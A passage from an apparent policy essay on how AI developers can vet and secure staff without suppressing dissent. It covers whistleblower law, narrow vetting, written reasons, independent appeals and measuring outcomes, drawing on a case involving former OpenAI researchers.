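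The law is fairly narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a danger may not be covered. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients.

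It does help when an employer may have had mixed motives. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. That is much harder to prove if the company never wrote its reasons down.

Two broader laws fill some of the gaps. California's whistleblower statute protects employees in any job, but mainly when they report a suspected violation of the law, and an AI company can take serious risks without breaking the law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. It doesn't allow them to disclose the secret publicly.

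It is unclear whether any of these laws would help the three former OpenAI researchers. Korbak and Balesni describe their contacts with outsiders as part of their jobs, not as reports of wrongdoing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the end of October to protect the company's whistleblowers. The request suggests the lawmakers did not want to rely on existing law alone.

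Monitoring can unintentionally weaken legal protection for whistleblowers. A company that records messages, downloads and web traffic may be able to identify who used an anonymous reporting channel or wrote to the attorney general. Developers should therefore run the anonymous channel outside the systems their security teams monitor, and forbid those teams from searching for the source of a protected report.

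### Lowering the costs

Most of these costs depend on both how a company designs its controls and how strict they are. The evidence that better designs reduce these costs is weak, though it is stronger for some measures than for others.

#### Narrow scope

Limiting intensive vetting to fewer people saves time and deters fewer applicants. If a company asked each of its 2,000 employees to spend five hours on a detailed personal questionnaire, that would take 10,000 hours. If it instead spent 40 hours vetting each of 50 weight custodians, it would use only 2,000 hours and would examine the people who could do the most damage far more carefully.

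The select agent program's Tier 1 rules also limited who needs an assessment, but nobody seems to have measured how much money or research this saved. The reasoning is still convincing, because people who no longer need an assessment lose no time to it.

Vetting has to be narrow in what it asks as well as whom it covers. A company that needs to know about secret foreign employment can ask about that without asking for every family contact abroad. It should also show applicants the questions before they accept a job, so they don't imagine something worse.

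#### Written rules and written reasons

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The company could list what staff may share with an evaluator, what needs approval, and who can give that approval on the same day. This would help the company too, because anyone who ignored the rules would have a much weaker excuse.

If a company removes someone's access or dismisses them for security reasons, it should give them the reasons in writing. The military's biological program already does this for people it suspends. Having to write the reasons down forces the decision-maker to say which rule the person broke and how, and makes it harder for the company to change its explanation later. The company may need to leave out details that would expose a source or an investigation, but it can usually still say what the person did wrong.

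#### Appeals

The evidence is strongest for appeals. About one in 11 of the Pentagon's written reasons for refusing contractors a clearance failed independent review, so such reviews catch errors by trained officials. The appeals against the FBI's security risk assessments in 2024 all failed, but those cases concern simple facts, such as whether someone has a conviction, which leave much less room for error than judgements about trust.

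Berger and colleagues likewise say that programs will succeed if they include an appeals process, encourage open communication and improve with experience. This claim comes from the opinions of people at the meeting rather than from a test.

An appeal protects dissent only if whoever hears it is independent of the managers the employee has criticised. An AI company could use a retired judge or an outside arbitrator allowed to read confidential evidence. It should be possible to restore the employee's job or access promptly, since a finding in their favour a year later is of little use if their project has ended.

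#### Separating security from management

Someone outside an employee's chain of command should decide whether that employee is a security risk. According to Korbak, OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. His account doesn't show who made the decision. But when the same part of a company manages the safety work, hears researchers' objections and tells those researchers they have been dismissed, employees will find it hard to believe that the objections played no part.

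According to Berger and colleagues, some defence institutions have an independent board that works with the security office to judge whether staff are reliable. At universities, the biological safety office often runs the program. Either arrangement is better than leaving the decision to a supervisor. But a security office can also be biased, because people will blame it for a theft and rarely for the loss of a good researcher. A board should therefore include someone whose job is to defend the research.

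#### Measuring the effects

Institutions could do much more to find out whether these measures work. Berger and colleagues suggest tracking how many people work on sensitive research and whether staff report more problems. Both numbers are ambiguous. For example, more reports could mean that staff trust the system more or that the workplace has become worse, so a company would need to look at what the reports contain and how they were resolved.

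Other measures are easier to interpret. A company can record how long people wait for access, how often appeals change decisions, and whether employees who raise safety concerns lose access more often than similar colleagues who don't. It can also ask candidates who turn down a job whether the vetting influenced their decision. Candidates would have less reason to soften their answers if an outside auditor collected them.
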